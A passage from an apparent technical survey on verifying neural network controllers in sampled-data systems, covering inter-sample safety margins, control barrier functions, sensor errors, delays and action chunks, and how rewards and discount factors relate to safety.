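from the unsafe set, the vehicle never enters it between samples. In the example vδ/2 is 0.5 metres. The samples at 2 and 3 metres are only 0.25 metres from the obstacle, so the trace fails the test, as it should.

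The margin can be halved because the argument uses the samples both before and after a given moment. A controller has only the current sample when it decides, and the vehicle can then travel the full vδ, or 1 metre, before the next decision. Using the smaller margin therefore also requires a prediction of the next state.

The same rule applies to the pendulum. The competition's discrete-time version of the problem checks the angle only at steps 10 to 20. If the pendulum never swings faster than 1 radian per second, its angle is always within 0.025 radians of the nearest sample. Proving that the sampled angles lie strictly between 0.025 and 0.975 radians would then prove that the angle stays between 0 and 1 radian for the whole half-second.

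### A smaller margin from acceleration

A speed limit is a crude description of motion, since it allows the plant to dart sideways and back within one step. Real plants have inertia. If the acceleration never exceeds a, then between two samples the position stays within aδ²/8 of the straight line that joins them. (The worst case is constant acceleration, where the gap is largest halfway through the step, at ½a(δ/2)².)

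In one case of VerticalCAS, the aircraft collision-avoidance problem, a margin based on the acceleration limit is small enough to prove the aircraft safe, but one based on the speed limit is not. The aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and sinks at 22.5 feet per second, and the gap has to stay above 100 feet. The smallest recorded gap was 102.8 feet. With the starting sink rate as the speed limit, the margin vδ/2 is 11.3 feet, which guarantees a gap of only 91.5 feet. With the pull-up of 9.4 feet per second squared as the acceleration limit, the margin aδ²/8 is 1.2 feet, which guarantees at least 101.6 feet. The true minimum was 102.0 feet.

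### Published margins and what they cost

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, build margins of this kind into the controller. A control barrier function is a barrier that the controller consults while it runs. Call it h, with h ≤ 0 on the safe states. In continuous time the controller may choose any action for which

dh/dt ≤ α(−h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary h may rise quickly, and at the boundary it may not rise at all. Checking this only at the samples isn't enough, because h can keep rising while the action stays fixed. The remedy is to subtract a controller margin ν from the right-hand side.

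Breeden and colleagues compare several ways to compute ν. Their best one uses the second derivative of h, much like the acceleration margin above. Suppose that this second derivative never exceeds η during the step, and that the controller makes sure at each decision that

dh/dt ≤ −(γ/δ) h_k − ½δη

for some γ between 0 and 1 (γ must be above 0). At time τ into the step, h is at most its starting value plus τ times its starting rate plus ½ητ². Inserting the condition gives

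h ≤ (1 − γτ/δ) h_k − ½ητ(δ − τ)

If h_k ≤ 0, both terms on the right are zero or negative for every τ from 0 to δ. So the system stays safe throughout the step, including at the next decision, where the same argument applies.

The tightened condition may keep the system out of a strip along the boundary even though the strip is safe. Breeden and colleagues call the strip's depth the physical margin and measure it in units of h. The next table shows their results for a simple vehicle that travels at up to 5 units per second around an obstacle with a radius of 10. Each value is the smallest physical margin that the method can achieve over the permitted choices of α, with one margin for the whole safe set.

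| How the margin is computed | δ = 0.1 s | δ = 0.01 s | δ = 0.001 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older exponential bound | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 420 | 0.010 |
| Top speed times δ | 0.54 | 0.054 | 0.0054 |
| Worst change over the states reachable in one step | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
| Second derivative | 0.013 | 0.00013 | 0.0000013 |

At a time step δ of 0.1 seconds, the older bound is useless because it excludes a strip far larger than any vehicle's surroundings. The speed-based margin is about 5 × 0.1, or 0.5. This margin is proportional to δ and the second-derivative margin to δ², so running the controller ten times as fast makes the speed-based strip ten times narrower and the second-derivative strip a hundred times narrower.

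The wide margins visibly affected the simulations, which used a time step of 0.1 seconds. With three of the seven variants that Breeden and colleagues tested, the vehicle turned away from its target. In a second problem, a spacecraft had to turn without pointing an instrument at the sun, and with three variants it drifted away from the target direction. In a final test, the vehicle's path led through a corridor 0.3 units wide. The vehicle drove through with the second-derivative margin but stopped with the best of the others.

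A margin can also require more than the actuators can deliver. Breeden and colleagues give conditions that rule this out for their best method. They assume that α is linear with slope Γ, that the actuators can always satisfy the continuous-time condition with some amount m to spare, and that the second derivative of h never exceeds M. A suitable action then exists in every safe state as long as the time step δ is at most 2m/M and at most γ/Γ. Weaker actuators reduce m, which lowers the first of these limits.

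Liu, Xiao and Belta (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical and Finite-Time Constrained Control*, extend the second-derivative idea to requirements that the action affects only indirectly, as when a torque changes a pendulum's angle by first changing its velocity. Their margin, ½Mδ, vanishes as δ goes to zero, and M now bounds the second derivative of a function built from the barrier and its lower derivatives. They point out that the tightened conditions for several requirements can contradict each other and leave no permissible action, so they add to each condition a variable that can relax it.

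Similar margins now appear in different applications. *Adversarial Robustness for Matrix Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (2026) bounds how far the barrier condition can drift during a step when several agents move together. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) uses a robust barrier to keep a robot safe throughout the interval between decisions, at least in the deterministic version of its problem. *Safe Payload Transfer with Ship-Mounted Cranes* applies the margin to the barrier's predicted value at the next sample instead of to its rate of change.

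Most of this work is about controllers that solve an optimisation problem at each step, but the guarantee in Breeden and colleagues' paper doesn't depend on where the action comes from. If a trained network's output doesn't satisfy the inequality in every safe state, a filter can replace each action that violates it with the nearest one that satisfies it. Breeden and colleagues' simulations apply such a filter to a simple control law that ignores the obstacle, and a network could take the place of that law.

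### When a discrete-time proof covers the plant

A safety proof about a discrete-time model carries over to the plant if two gaps are closed. The map's error at the decision moments needs a guaranteed upper bound, and the proof has to hold for every next state within that bound. The motion between decisions then needs a margin or an enclosure of its own. (An exact map has no error, so only the second gap remains.)

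For stability, there is a general theorem about the first gap. In the version by Nešić and Loría, a controller that stabilises the approximate model for all small enough steps also stabilises the exact one for all small enough steps, provided that the two models are consistent. Roughly, they are consistent if neighbouring states don't separate too fast in the approximate model and its one-step error shrinks faster than the step, meaning that the error is at most δρ(δ), where ρ(δ) goes to zero with δ. The error satisfies this bound in the running example, where Euler's error is close to δ²|x| for small δ, but not for the cart, where it is at least ½δ|x₁ + 2x₂|.

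The theorem doesn't specify how short the time step must be to certify a particular controller. It also guarantees only practical stability, which means that the state ends up near the target, at a distance that shortening the step can reduce. *Semiglobal exponential input-to-state stability of sampled-data systems* (2020) notes that most results of this type guarantee no more than this, and that the conditions for transferring full convergence are very stringent.

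For one given δ, it is better to calculate the error. If the plant has Lipschitz constant L under a fixed action, the error of one Euler step is at most

½ δ² L e^{Lδ} |f(s_k, a_k)|

In the running example, L is 1 and the initial rate has size 2|x_k|, so the error bound is δ²e^δ|x_k|. At δ = 0.3 the bound is 0.12|x_k|. Euler predicts 0.4x_k, so the true next state lies between 0.28x_k and 0.52x_k. The certificate B = x² − 1 holds throughout that range, and therefore for the plant at its decision moments. At δ = 0.8 the bound is 1.42|x_k|, so the range is −2.02x_k to 0.82x_k. The certificate fails at −2.02x_k, so this check rejects the false proof. The check accepts every step up to about 0.62 seconds, while the true limit is 0.693 seconds.

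At the decision moments, x now stays between −1 and 1. The unsafe states begin at 1.5, which leaves 0.5 for the motion in between. The speed during a step is at most 2e^δ, so the speed margin vδ/2 is δe^δ, which is less than 0.5 only for steps up to 0.35 seconds. In this plant the acceleration always has the same size as the speed, so the acceleration margin aδ²/8 is δ²e^δ/4, or 0.18 at a step of 0.62 seconds. For the same loop, the proof therefore covers all steps up to 0.62 seconds with the acceleration margin, but only up to 0.35 seconds with the speed margin.

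In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) follow the first part of this method on a larger scale. They train networks as certificates for groups of robots and columns of vehicles. Their verification conditions allow for discretisation and approximation errors, so a certificate that only just holds for the model doesn't pass.

The other approach skips the discrete-time model and encloses the plant's continuous motion over the whole step. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between two calculations. It first uses CROWN, which immrax also uses, to bound the network's output over all the states the plant might be in when the controller chooses an action. It then treats the action as an extra, constant state variable and tracks state and action together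 through the control interval with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that is guaranteed to contain the polynomial's error.

For the running example with δ = 0.5, a Taylor model with a quadratic polynomial in τ, the time since the last decision, is

x(τ) = (1 − 2τ − τ²) x_k + error

where the error lies between −0.069x_k and 0 for positive x_k. It holds at every τ from 0 to 0.5, so there is no gap between samples left to cover. If x_k is 1, it places the state at the end of the step between −0.319 and −0.250, and the true value is −0.297.

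## What the controller observes and when its action arrives

In the models so far, the network receives the plant's exact state, and its action takes effect immediately. Real controllers work from sensor readings, and their commands arrive after a delay.

To represent the sensor, one adds a function h that turns the state into an observation, o = h(s). The action is then

a = π(h(s))

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write the sensor as h(s, ξ), where s is the state and ξ stands for outside conditions that affect the reading, such as lighting and weather. The older model, in which the controller receives the state itself, is the case h(s, ξ) = s. They note that most verification research has dealt only with this case.

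### Missing and wrong information

A sensor may measure only part of the state. Suppose the pendulum has only an angle sensor, so h(θ, ω) = θ. The reading is 0.2 whether the ball is falling or swinging back up, so a network without memory has to output the same torque in both cases. More training can't fix this, because the input doesn't show which way the ball is moving. A controller that stores its previous reading can estimate the velocity. If the angle was 0.17 radians at the last decision and is 0.20 now, 0.05 seconds later, the ball is falling at about 0.6 radians per second.

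A sensor can also be wrong. In the running example, let the reading be x + e, where e is the error. With a time step of 0.5 seconds, the loop becomes

x_{k+1} = −0.297 x_k − 1.946 e_k

What an error of size 0.1 does to this loop depends on how the errors vary over time.

- Constant error: if a badly calibrated sensor always reads 0.1 too high, x settles at −0.15.
- Random error: the model needs a probability distribution for e. Zhi and colleagues call this distribution μ and add it to their definition of the system as a seventh part. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of x settles at 0.204.
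- Worst-case error: the model needs a set of allowed errors, here everything from −0.1 to 0.1, and the system has to be safe for every sequence of them. The worst sequence always exaggerates the distance from zero. When x is 0.277 the controller reads 0.377 and pushes too hard, which takes x to −0.277, and the same thing then happens in the other direction, forever.

The worst sequence of errors also depends on the time step δ. For any δ up to 0.405 seconds, no sequence does more lasting damage than the constant one. With a longer step, x overshoots zero, and an attacker can time the errors to increase the overshoot. The possible damage grows without limit as δ approaches 0.693 seconds, where the loop becomes unstable even without errors.

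Random and worst-case errors differ less than they seem to when the question is only whether the system is safe. Zhi and colleagues' certificate for safety with probability 1 must satisfy the step condition for every error that μ can produce, however rare. In the running example, B = x² − 1 satisfies it for all errors up to 0.36, because B(x_{k+1}) is then at most 0.3 B(x_k). (Zhi and colleagues write 1 − λ in place of λ, so their λ is 0.7 here.) Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so they will eventually drive x out of any bounded region. One can then only ask how likely this is within a given time.

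### The state-adversarial decision process

The worst-case form in reinforcement learning comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They start from a Markov decision process and add a set B(s) for each state s, which contains the false states that an adversary may show the controller when the true state is s. (This B has nothing to do with barrier certificates.) The adversary picks a state ŝ from B(s), the policy responds to ŝ, and the plant moves on from the true state s. For a policy that always gives the same action for the same input, the expected total reward against the strongest adversary satisfies

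V(s) = min Σ T(s, π(ŝ), s′) [ R(s, π(ŝ), s′) + γ V(s′) ]

where the minimum runs over all ŝ in B(s) and the sum over all next states s′. The false state ŝ appears only inside π.

The usual model for imperfect sensors is the partially observable Markov decision process, which gives each observation a fixed probability in each state. Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed probabilities can't represent an adversary who looks for the worst error.

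The adversary also changes which policies work well. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as any other. Zhang and colleagues construct a three-state example in which the adversary reduces the normally optimal policy's reward to zero, while a policy that acts at random still receives some reward. They also prove that, with an adversary, there may be no policy that is best from every state.

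They show that the loss in reward is at most a constant times the largest difference between the policy's behaviour at s and at any ŝ in B(s). They therefore add a training penalty for acting differently on neighbouring states. On a simulated inverted pendulum, ordinary training gave a reward of 1,000 without attacks and 92 under the strongest attack. With the better of two ways to compute the penalty, the reward stayed at 1,000 under attack. Training on attacked observations, a simpler defence, gave 39 or 82, depending on how many training steps were under attack. Both were worse than ordinary training.

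A less sensitive policy isn't always more robust. If the action in the running example is −Kx instead of −3x, a constant sensor error b shifts the resting point by Kb/(K − 1). An error of 0.1 then shifts x by 0.15 when K = 3 and by 0.3 when K = 1.5. The policy with the smaller K reacts less to the error, but it also corrects x less strongly while the plant keeps pushing x away from zero.

### A discount that disappears in closed loop

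Malili (2026), in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, found a related problem in neural networks that control simulated robot arms. The networks learned from human demonstrations to pick up a can and to fit a nut onto a peg. In training, they received the arm's exact position and the object's position with random noise added.

The networks learned to distrust the noisy reading, and they had something else to go on. A human demonstrator steers the arm towards the object, so the position of the arm is a clue to the position of the object. A trained network combines the clue with the reading and moves its estimate only a fraction

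α = V / (V + σ²)

of the way towards the reading. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and V is the variance of the error in the clue. For one type of network on the nut task, α was 0.23 at a noise level of 12 millimetres. This makes V about 43 square millimetres, so the network acted as if the arm's position located the nut to within about 6.5 millimetres. Malili measured V at one noise level and used it to predict α at others. Ten such predictions were off by 0.025 on average.

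With an α of 0.23, only about a quarter of a sensor error should reach the actions, but only when a human drives the arm. In deployment the network drives, so the arm's position reflects the network's own earlier estimates and is no longer independent evidence of where the object is. If the sensor reading is always 10 millimetres too far to the left, the arm drifts left, and its position then seems to confirm the reading. Until the gripper touches something, the network receives exactly the inputs it would get if the object really were 10 millimetres further left.

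Malili tested constant errors in closed loop. All 15 policies that passed the preset quality checks followed the error more than α would suggest. Malili had predicted that all of them would follow it fully, but only 8 did. Policies with a lower α also tended to succeed less often. The noise was artificial and there were only two training runs per configuration, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real robots. The argument about the arm's position doesn't depend on those numbers, and it is another case in which an offline test makes the network look better than it is.

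### Cameras

A camera is much harder to model mathematically than a position sensor with an error. In the taxiing problem, the relevant state has two entries, but even the tiny image the network receives has 128 (*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, 2021). Nobody has a formula for h, the map from state to image, because each pixel also depends on the light, the weather and the surface of the runway.

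A camera's next image depends on where the controller has just steered, so picking image sequences at random doesn't work. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024) argue that a valid sequence can only come from simulating the whole loop. They vary the surroundings from test to test and use the simulator to generate the images.

For proofs, researchers usually replace the camera with a learned image generator g(s, z), as in the taxiing study. The list z accounts for the differences between images taken in the same state. A proof covers every image that g can produce for the permitted values of z. Applying it to the real aircraft requires assuming that these images include everything the real camera could show, or at least everything that would change the controller's action.

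It is hard to judge whether this is true when z has no physical meaning, as in the generative adversarial networks (GANs) that earlier studies used. Akinwande and colleagues instead train a generator in which each entry of z is a physical quantity with a known range. Their analysis lets z change at every step, although z stayed fixed within each training run. This is conservative, because the proof must also cover light that flickers 20 times a second. They acknowledge that they trained and tested the generator on simulated images and have no guarantee that it matches the camera it replaces.

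They tested their proof method on the braking car from the section on continuous feedback, where Cai and colleagues had left 38.7 percent of the cells undecided at 20 Hz. With the same greyscale GAN, the new method decided all 10,000 cells, proving 6,536 safe and finding unsafe runs in the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

No controller could stop the car in time from most of those 3,464 cells. The car's equations allow a deceleration of at most 7.93 metres per second squared, so from speed v the car needs at least v²/15.86 metres to stop. The obstacle is closer than that in about 31.5 percent of the starting region. The controller is therefore close to the best possible one, at least for the images that the GAN generates.

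That last condition is a serious limitation, because the GAN scored 0.449 against held-out frames on a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical images. The complete result therefore applies to a car whose camera is modelled rather inaccurately. Akinwande and colleagues' own colour generator scored 0.823, but after 550 hours the method had decided only a little over 80 percent of the cells with it and had yet to start on nearly all of the rest. They also had to replace the part of the network that estimates distance with a type that is easier to analyse. The original was more than twice as accurate, but they could verify only 10 cells with it within ten hours, compared with 120 for the replacement.

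A closed-loop model can also leave out the images. In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) join the sensor, the state estimator and the controller into one closed loop whose only outside inputs are disturbances and perception errors. They treat the estimate as the true state plus a bounded error and take the worst case. They say this loses no generality, since the bound can always be made large enough. But choosing the bound requires knowing how large the error can be on unseen images, and a very large bound may make the proof fail. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) takes a middle course by bounding how each pixel changes when objects in the scene move, which suits changes in geometry better than changes in weather.

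### An action that arrives one step late

Now suppose that the sensor is perfect but every action takes effect one step late. In the running example, the action during step k is the one that the network computed from the previous state, −3x_{k−1}, so

x_{k+1} = e^δ x_k − 3(e^δ − 1) x_{k−1}

To find out when the state dies out, try x_k = z^k, where z is now just a number. This gives

z² − e^δ z + 3(e^δ − 1) = 0

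The state dies out if both solutions are smaller than 1 in size. Their product is 3(e^δ − 1). For δ above about 0.096 they are complex numbers of equal size, so each has size √(3(e^δ − 1)). This is below 1 only while e^δ is less than 4/3, which gives

δ < ln(4/3) ≈ 0.288 seconds

(For shorter steps, both solutions are ordinary numbers between 0 and 1.) Without the delay, the limit was 0.693 seconds.

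With δ = 0.5, a start at x = 1 and no action pending, the trace is 1, 1.649, 0.772, −1.936, −4.694. In the third step the plant receives −4.95, which the network computed from x = 1.649. By then x has fallen to 0.772, so the action drives it past zero to −1.936. Without the delay, the same network with the same time step brought x from 1 to −0.026 in three steps.

A late observation has the same effect as a late action. If the network receives x_{k−1} at step k and acts on it at once, the equation is the same as when it receives x_{k−1} on time and its action arrives one step late. *Neural Laplace Control for Continuous-time Delayed Systems* (Holt, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses this equivalence to treat every constant delay as an action delay.

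The continuous-feedback model can include a delay τ as well. The running example becomes dx/dt = x(t) − 3x(t − τ), which is stable for τ below about 0.435 seconds. This fits the sampled result. An action that starts one step late and then stays constant for a step is between one and two steps old while it acts, or 1.5 steps on average, and 1.5 × 0.288 is 0.432. Holding an action therefore acts roughly like a delay of half a time step. (The rule gets less accurate for long steps.)

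### Adding the pending action to the state

With a delay, x alone no longer determines the next state. At δ = 0.2 and x = 1, the next state is 0.557 if the pending action is −3 and 1.886 if it is 3. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) describes this dependence on earlier states and actions as the central difficulty of learning with delays, because standard methods assume that the present state is enough.

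The fix is to count the pending action as part of the state. Call it w_k. Then

x_{k+1} = e^δ x_k + (e^δ − 1) w_k

w_{k+1} = −3x_k

The current pair (x, w) determines the next one, so barrier certificates, reachable sets and Markov decision processes apply again. For a delay of Δ steps, the enlarged state must include the Δ pending actions, so the set of enlarged states is S × A^Δ, as in *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026). According to *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025), researchers often prefer this approach because it lets them use conventional training algorithms unchanged. However, it makes the state space larger. With the five turn commands of ACAS Xu and a delay of three steps, each aircraft state becomes 125 enlarged states.

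Enlarging the state makes the model correct, but to stabilise the loop the controller must also use the pending action. In the running example, it can predict the state at which its new action will take effect, e^δ x_k + (e^δ − 1) w_k, and output −3 times that prediction. After the first step, each action is then −3 times the state at which it takes effect, and the loop is again stable for δ up to 0.693 seconds. *Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) lists such prediction as one of the main approaches to delay in reinforcement learning, alongside enlarged states and methods for random delays. The prediction is perfect here because the model is exact. With a wrong f or an unmeasured push, the controller would act on a wrong prediction.

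### Computation time, jitter and irregular samples

Clavière and colleagues also use the one-step delay to model ACAS Xu. Holding every command until the next period keeps the timing predictable, but the action then arrives a full period late even if the network computes it in a millisecond. In the running example with δ = 0.5, this delay alone makes the loop diverge.

Suppose instead that each action takes effect as soon as it is ready, c seconds after the sample. The plant receives the old action for c seconds and the new one for the rest of the step:

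x_{k+1} = (e^δ + 3 − 3e^{δ−c}) x_k − 3(e^δ − e^{δ−c}) x_{k−1}

With δ = 0.5, the loop is now stable for any constant c up to 0.226 seconds. The guarantee covers a smaller range if the computation time varies from step to step, which engineers call jitter. While c stays between 0 and 0.14 seconds, the absolute values of the two coefficients add up to less than 1, so each new state is smaller in magnitude than the larger of the two before it, whatever the sequence of delays. This argument fails between 0.14 and 0.226 seconds, although the loop may still be stable.

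A delay can even stabilise the loop. With δ = 0.7 and no delay, the running example diverges slowly. If every action arrives 0.1 seconds late, the state decays to zero, because each new action has less time to overshoot.

Sometimes nobody knows the delay. Holt and colleagues give the example of a satellite whose radio link delays commands and delivers measurements at irregular times. They also cite a car's hydraulic brakes, which can take more than 0.4 seconds to produce the desired deceleration. Their model is

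dx/dt = f(x(t), a(t − τ))

with a constant but unknown τ. Because τ is unknown, their controller keeps the latest observation and a record of past actions. If τ is certain to be shorter than some window, the actions in that window are enough. The method learns a model of the plant from old recordings and plans with it, and in simulated tests it came close to expert performance.

When delays are random, the model has to track more. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025), each message from the controller contains a table of actions for different possible delays. The receiving end picks the row that matches the actual delay and stores those actions in a buffer. The loop's state then includes the buffer and all messages still in transit.

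Irregular timing can also be deliberate. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, reduce communication by sending a new measurement to the network only when needed. In their event-triggered version, a monitor compares the current state with the last one sent and transmits when the difference is too large. In the self-triggered version, the controller calculates the next sampling time in advance.

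The running example shows why such a rule can be stable. Let x̂ be the last state sent, so the action is −3x̂ and dx/dt = −2x + 3(x − x̂). If the monitor sends a new state as soon as x differs from x̂ by half of |x|, the term 3(x − x̂) never exceeds 1.5|x| in magnitude. That is too small to outweigh −2x, so x always moves towards zero. The rule triggers every 0.154 seconds here, but the intervals would vary if the plant had several state variables or disturbances.

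Ma and colleagues derive conditions of this sort for feedforward networks and plants with bounded uncertainty. They also compute a region of starting states from which the loop is certain to settle. Their plant model is in discrete time and the monitor checks the state only at regular intervals, so these conditions don't cover the plant's motion between checks.

### Several actions for each observation

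Many recent robot policies output a list of H actions, called an action chunk, from a single observation. The robot carries out some or all of these actions before the network processes the next observation. Malili's networks, for example, predict 16 actions, and the robot executes 8 of them, which takes 0.4 seconds.

*ODE Policy* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that executing a chunk without using new observations often works better than updating the action at every observation. This contradicts the usual experience in control engineering that faster feedback is better. The plant may partly explain the result. Malili cites a proof that chunks prevent imitation errors from growing exponentially if the plant is stable without feedback. A robot arm is usually stable without feedback from the network, because the network only sets targets and a low-level controller steers the arm towards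 them. The running example isn't stable without feedback. If a push moves x by 0.01 just after an observation, the deviation grows to 0.015 after 0.4 seconds and to 0.074 after 2 seconds.

A model of a policy that outputs a chunk of H actions from each observation needs two time steps, δ between actions and Hδ between observations. The model's state has to include the actions left in the current chunk. If a person steps in front of the robot just after an observation, the robot can't respond until it has made the next observation, Hδ after the last, and the network has finished computing.

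Chunks can also differ where they meet, which makes the command jump. Jia and colleagues avoid this with a network that outputs the rate at which the action should change. The controller adds these changes to the last action, which therefore becomes part of the loop's state. After one pass through the training data, their policy succeeded in 79.2 percent of trials on a standard set of simulated tasks, compared with at most 43.2 percent for the alternatives. These figures don't measure safety, because a robot can pass through an unsafe state and still complete its task.

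### Controllers with memory

A stored advisory, a list of past actions and a half-finished chunk are all forms of memory. A recurrent network has a more general kind. It carries a list of numbers m from one decision to the next and learns how to update it:

m_k = G(m_{k−1}, o_k)

a_k = π(m_k)

The state of the loop is now the pair (s, m), so the starting set must specify the initial memory as well as the initial state of the plant.

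Memory can supply a missing velocity or average out noise, but it also changes how the loop moves. Suppose the controller in the running example smooths its readings with

m_k = ½ m_{k−1} + ½ o_k

and outputs −3m_k. With δ = 0.5 and exact readings, the swings of x now shrink by only 9 percent per step instead of 70. With random errors of standard deviation 0.1, the standard deviation of x rises from 0.204 to 0.225, so the smoothing makes the noise problem slightly worse. The average contains old readings, and the loop pays for them as it would for a delay.

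A learned memory may do better than this fixed average if it receives the right inputs. Holt and colleagues describe using a recurrent network to summarise past actions and cope with a known type of delay. They also mention an earlier benchmark in which a recurrent network given only the current state and action failed to learn the delay.

Each number the controller remembers also adds a dimension to any analysis that divides the state space into cells. The taxiing study divided each of two variables into 128 intervals, giving 16,384 cells. Adding one remembered number, divided just as finely, would raise the total to about 2.1 million.

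## What rewards and traces say about safety

Engineers train a controller to earn a high return, but its safety depends on the plant's trajectory. The return and the trajectory are easy to confuse because the same run produces both.

### Reward, return and trace

After step i the training algorithm receives the reward

r_i = R(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1})

which depends on the state before the step, the action and the state after it. The return is the sum of these numbers over a run. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, it is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. The trace is the list of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.

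Take the running example with a time step of 0.5 seconds and a reward of −x_i² per step, which favours states near zero. The trace 1, −0.297, 0.088, −0.026 has an undiscounted return of −1.097. Many other traces have the same return, so the return doesn't reveal which states the plant visited.

The rewards tell the training algorithm which way to change the weights. When training ends, the weights stop changing, and from then on the next state depends only on the plant and the policy. Deleting R from the model leaves every trace as it was. Tian and colleagues accordingly mention the reward only in connection with training and leave it out of their six-part definition. Zhi and colleagues include R in theirs, but their definitions of safety refer only to states. (A controller that keeps learning while it operates is an exception, because its rewards still change π.)

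### A high return from an unsafe run

Suppose a robot receives 100 for reaching its goal, −1 for every step and −10 for every recorded step in a hazard. A short route takes 10 steps, 2 of them hazardous, for a return of 100 − 10 − 20 = 70. A safe route takes 45 steps, for a return of 100 − 45 = 55. An algorithm that correctly maximises the return will choose the short route.

A large enough penalty makes the safe route better, but how large depends on both routes. Here it must exceed 17.5 per hazardous step. If the safe detour took 80 steps, it would have to exceed 35. A designer who doesn't know the routes in advance can't calculate this threshold.

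Choosing a penalty is harder when the hazard occurs by chance. If only one run in a thousand on the short route meets the hazard, for two steps, the average penalty is 0.002 times the penalty per step, so the penalty per step must exceed 17,500 to deter the shortcut. For any finite penalty, the shortcut still gives the higher average return if the risk is small enough. A penalty can also be too large. If even the safest route has this one-in-a-thousand risk and a run ends after 100 steps, then with a penalty above 77,500 the best policy is to stand still and accept a total reward of −100.

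A constrained decision process leaves hazards out of the reward and counts them in a second number for each step, the cost. The optimal policy is the one with the highest return among those whose average total cost stays within a limit. The designer no longer has to decide how many steps of delay a hazard is worth. However, the limit usually applies to an average over runs. If the limit is 0.1 hazardous steps per run, the robot can take the short route in one run out of twenty. Without the penalty term, the average return is then 56.75, compared with 55 for always taking the safe route, so the optimal policy takes the short route as often as the limit allows.

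Setting the limit on average cost to zero rules out hazards in theory, but the algorithm estimates that average from simulated runs, and a thousand runs without a hazard are still compatible with a risk of about 0.3 percent per run.

One can also state safety as a requirement on the trace, such as "no state is in the unsafe set", and check it separately from the reward. Speed then can't offset danger. Stating the requirement doesn't produce a policy that meets it, though, and such a policy may earn less reward, as the repaired controllers in the discrete-time section did. A robot that never moves also satisfies the requirement. If these approaches use only the recorded states, they all miss a hazard that the plant crosses between two samples.

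### Discounting in seconds

With a discount factor γ, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 this is 100, so people describe the controller's horizon as about 100 steps, which is 5 seconds if the time step is 0.05 seconds and 1 second if it is 0.01 seconds.

Suppose a collision lies 3 seconds ahead and the discount factor γ is 0.99. With a 0.05-second step, the collision is 60 steps away and its penalty is weighted by 0.99⁶⁰, or 55 percent. With a 0.01-second step, it is 300 steps away and the weight falls to 5 percent. An engineer who runs the controller five times as often without changing γ therefore almost removes the collision from the training objective. Keeping the horizon at 5 seconds with the shorter step requires raising γ to 0.998.

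Doya (2000), in *Reinforcement Learning In Continuous Time and Space*, defines the return in physical time from the outset:

V(x(t)) = ∫ₜ^∞ e^{−(s−t)/τ} r(x(s), u(s)) ds

Here r is a reward per second, s is a later time and τ is a time constant in seconds. Dividing time into steps of δ gives γ = 1 − δ/τ, which is close to e^{−δ/τ} for short steps. With τ = 5 seconds, this gives the 0.99 and 0.998 above. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025) uses this rule to train simulated legged robots at control rates from 3 to 20 Hz. It sets τ to 2 seconds, so γ is 0.833 at 3 Hz and 0.975 at 20 Hz.

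The per-step reward also has to scale with the length of the step. If the robot above decides twice as often but moves exactly as before, the safe route takes 90 steps instead of 45 and earns 10 instead of 55. Halving the two per-step penalties, to −0.5 and −5, restores the old returns. The reward of 100 for reaching the goal should stay the same because it comes once per run.

The time step can matter when comparing published scores. In *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), policies scored slightly higher when tested with a larger time step. The paper attributes this to its end-of-run reward, which it made proportional to the step, as is conventional in discrete-time algorithms. Otherwise, the test step had little effect.

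### Why actions become hard to tell apart

Many learning algorithms perform worse with a shorter time step, even though the controller can react sooner and the discount and rewards have been rescaled.

They rely on the function Q(s, a) from the discrete-time section, which is the return from taking action a for one step and then following the policy. V(s) is the return from following the policy throughout. If the step is very short, one unusual action barely changes the return, so Q(s, a) is almost equal to V(s) for every a.

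The running example shows how fast the difference disappears. Let the reward be −x² per second, so the reward for a step is −δx_k², and let τ be 5 seconds. The plant starts at x = 1. The table compares the usual action, −3, with doing nothing for one step and then returning to the usual policy.

| δ (s) | Return with −3 | Return with 0 first | Difference | Difference divided by δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
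| 0.1 | −0.257 | −0.408 | 0.151 | 1.51 |
| 0.01 | −0.240 | −0.254 | 0.014 | 1.44 |
| 0.001 | −0.2383 | −0.2397 | 0.0014 | 1.43 |

A network that estimates these returns to within 0.01 will rank the two actions correctly at a step of 0.1 seconds. At 0.001 seconds, its possible error is seven times the difference between the returns, so it could easily rank doing nothing higher.

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, prove that this happens in general. During one step, the reward and the change of state are both proportional to δ. If V is a smooth function of the state, it also changes by an amount proportional to δ, so

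Q(s, a) = V(s) + O(δ)

where O(δ) stands for a term that shrinks at least in proportion to δ. In the limit, Q contains no information about which action is better.

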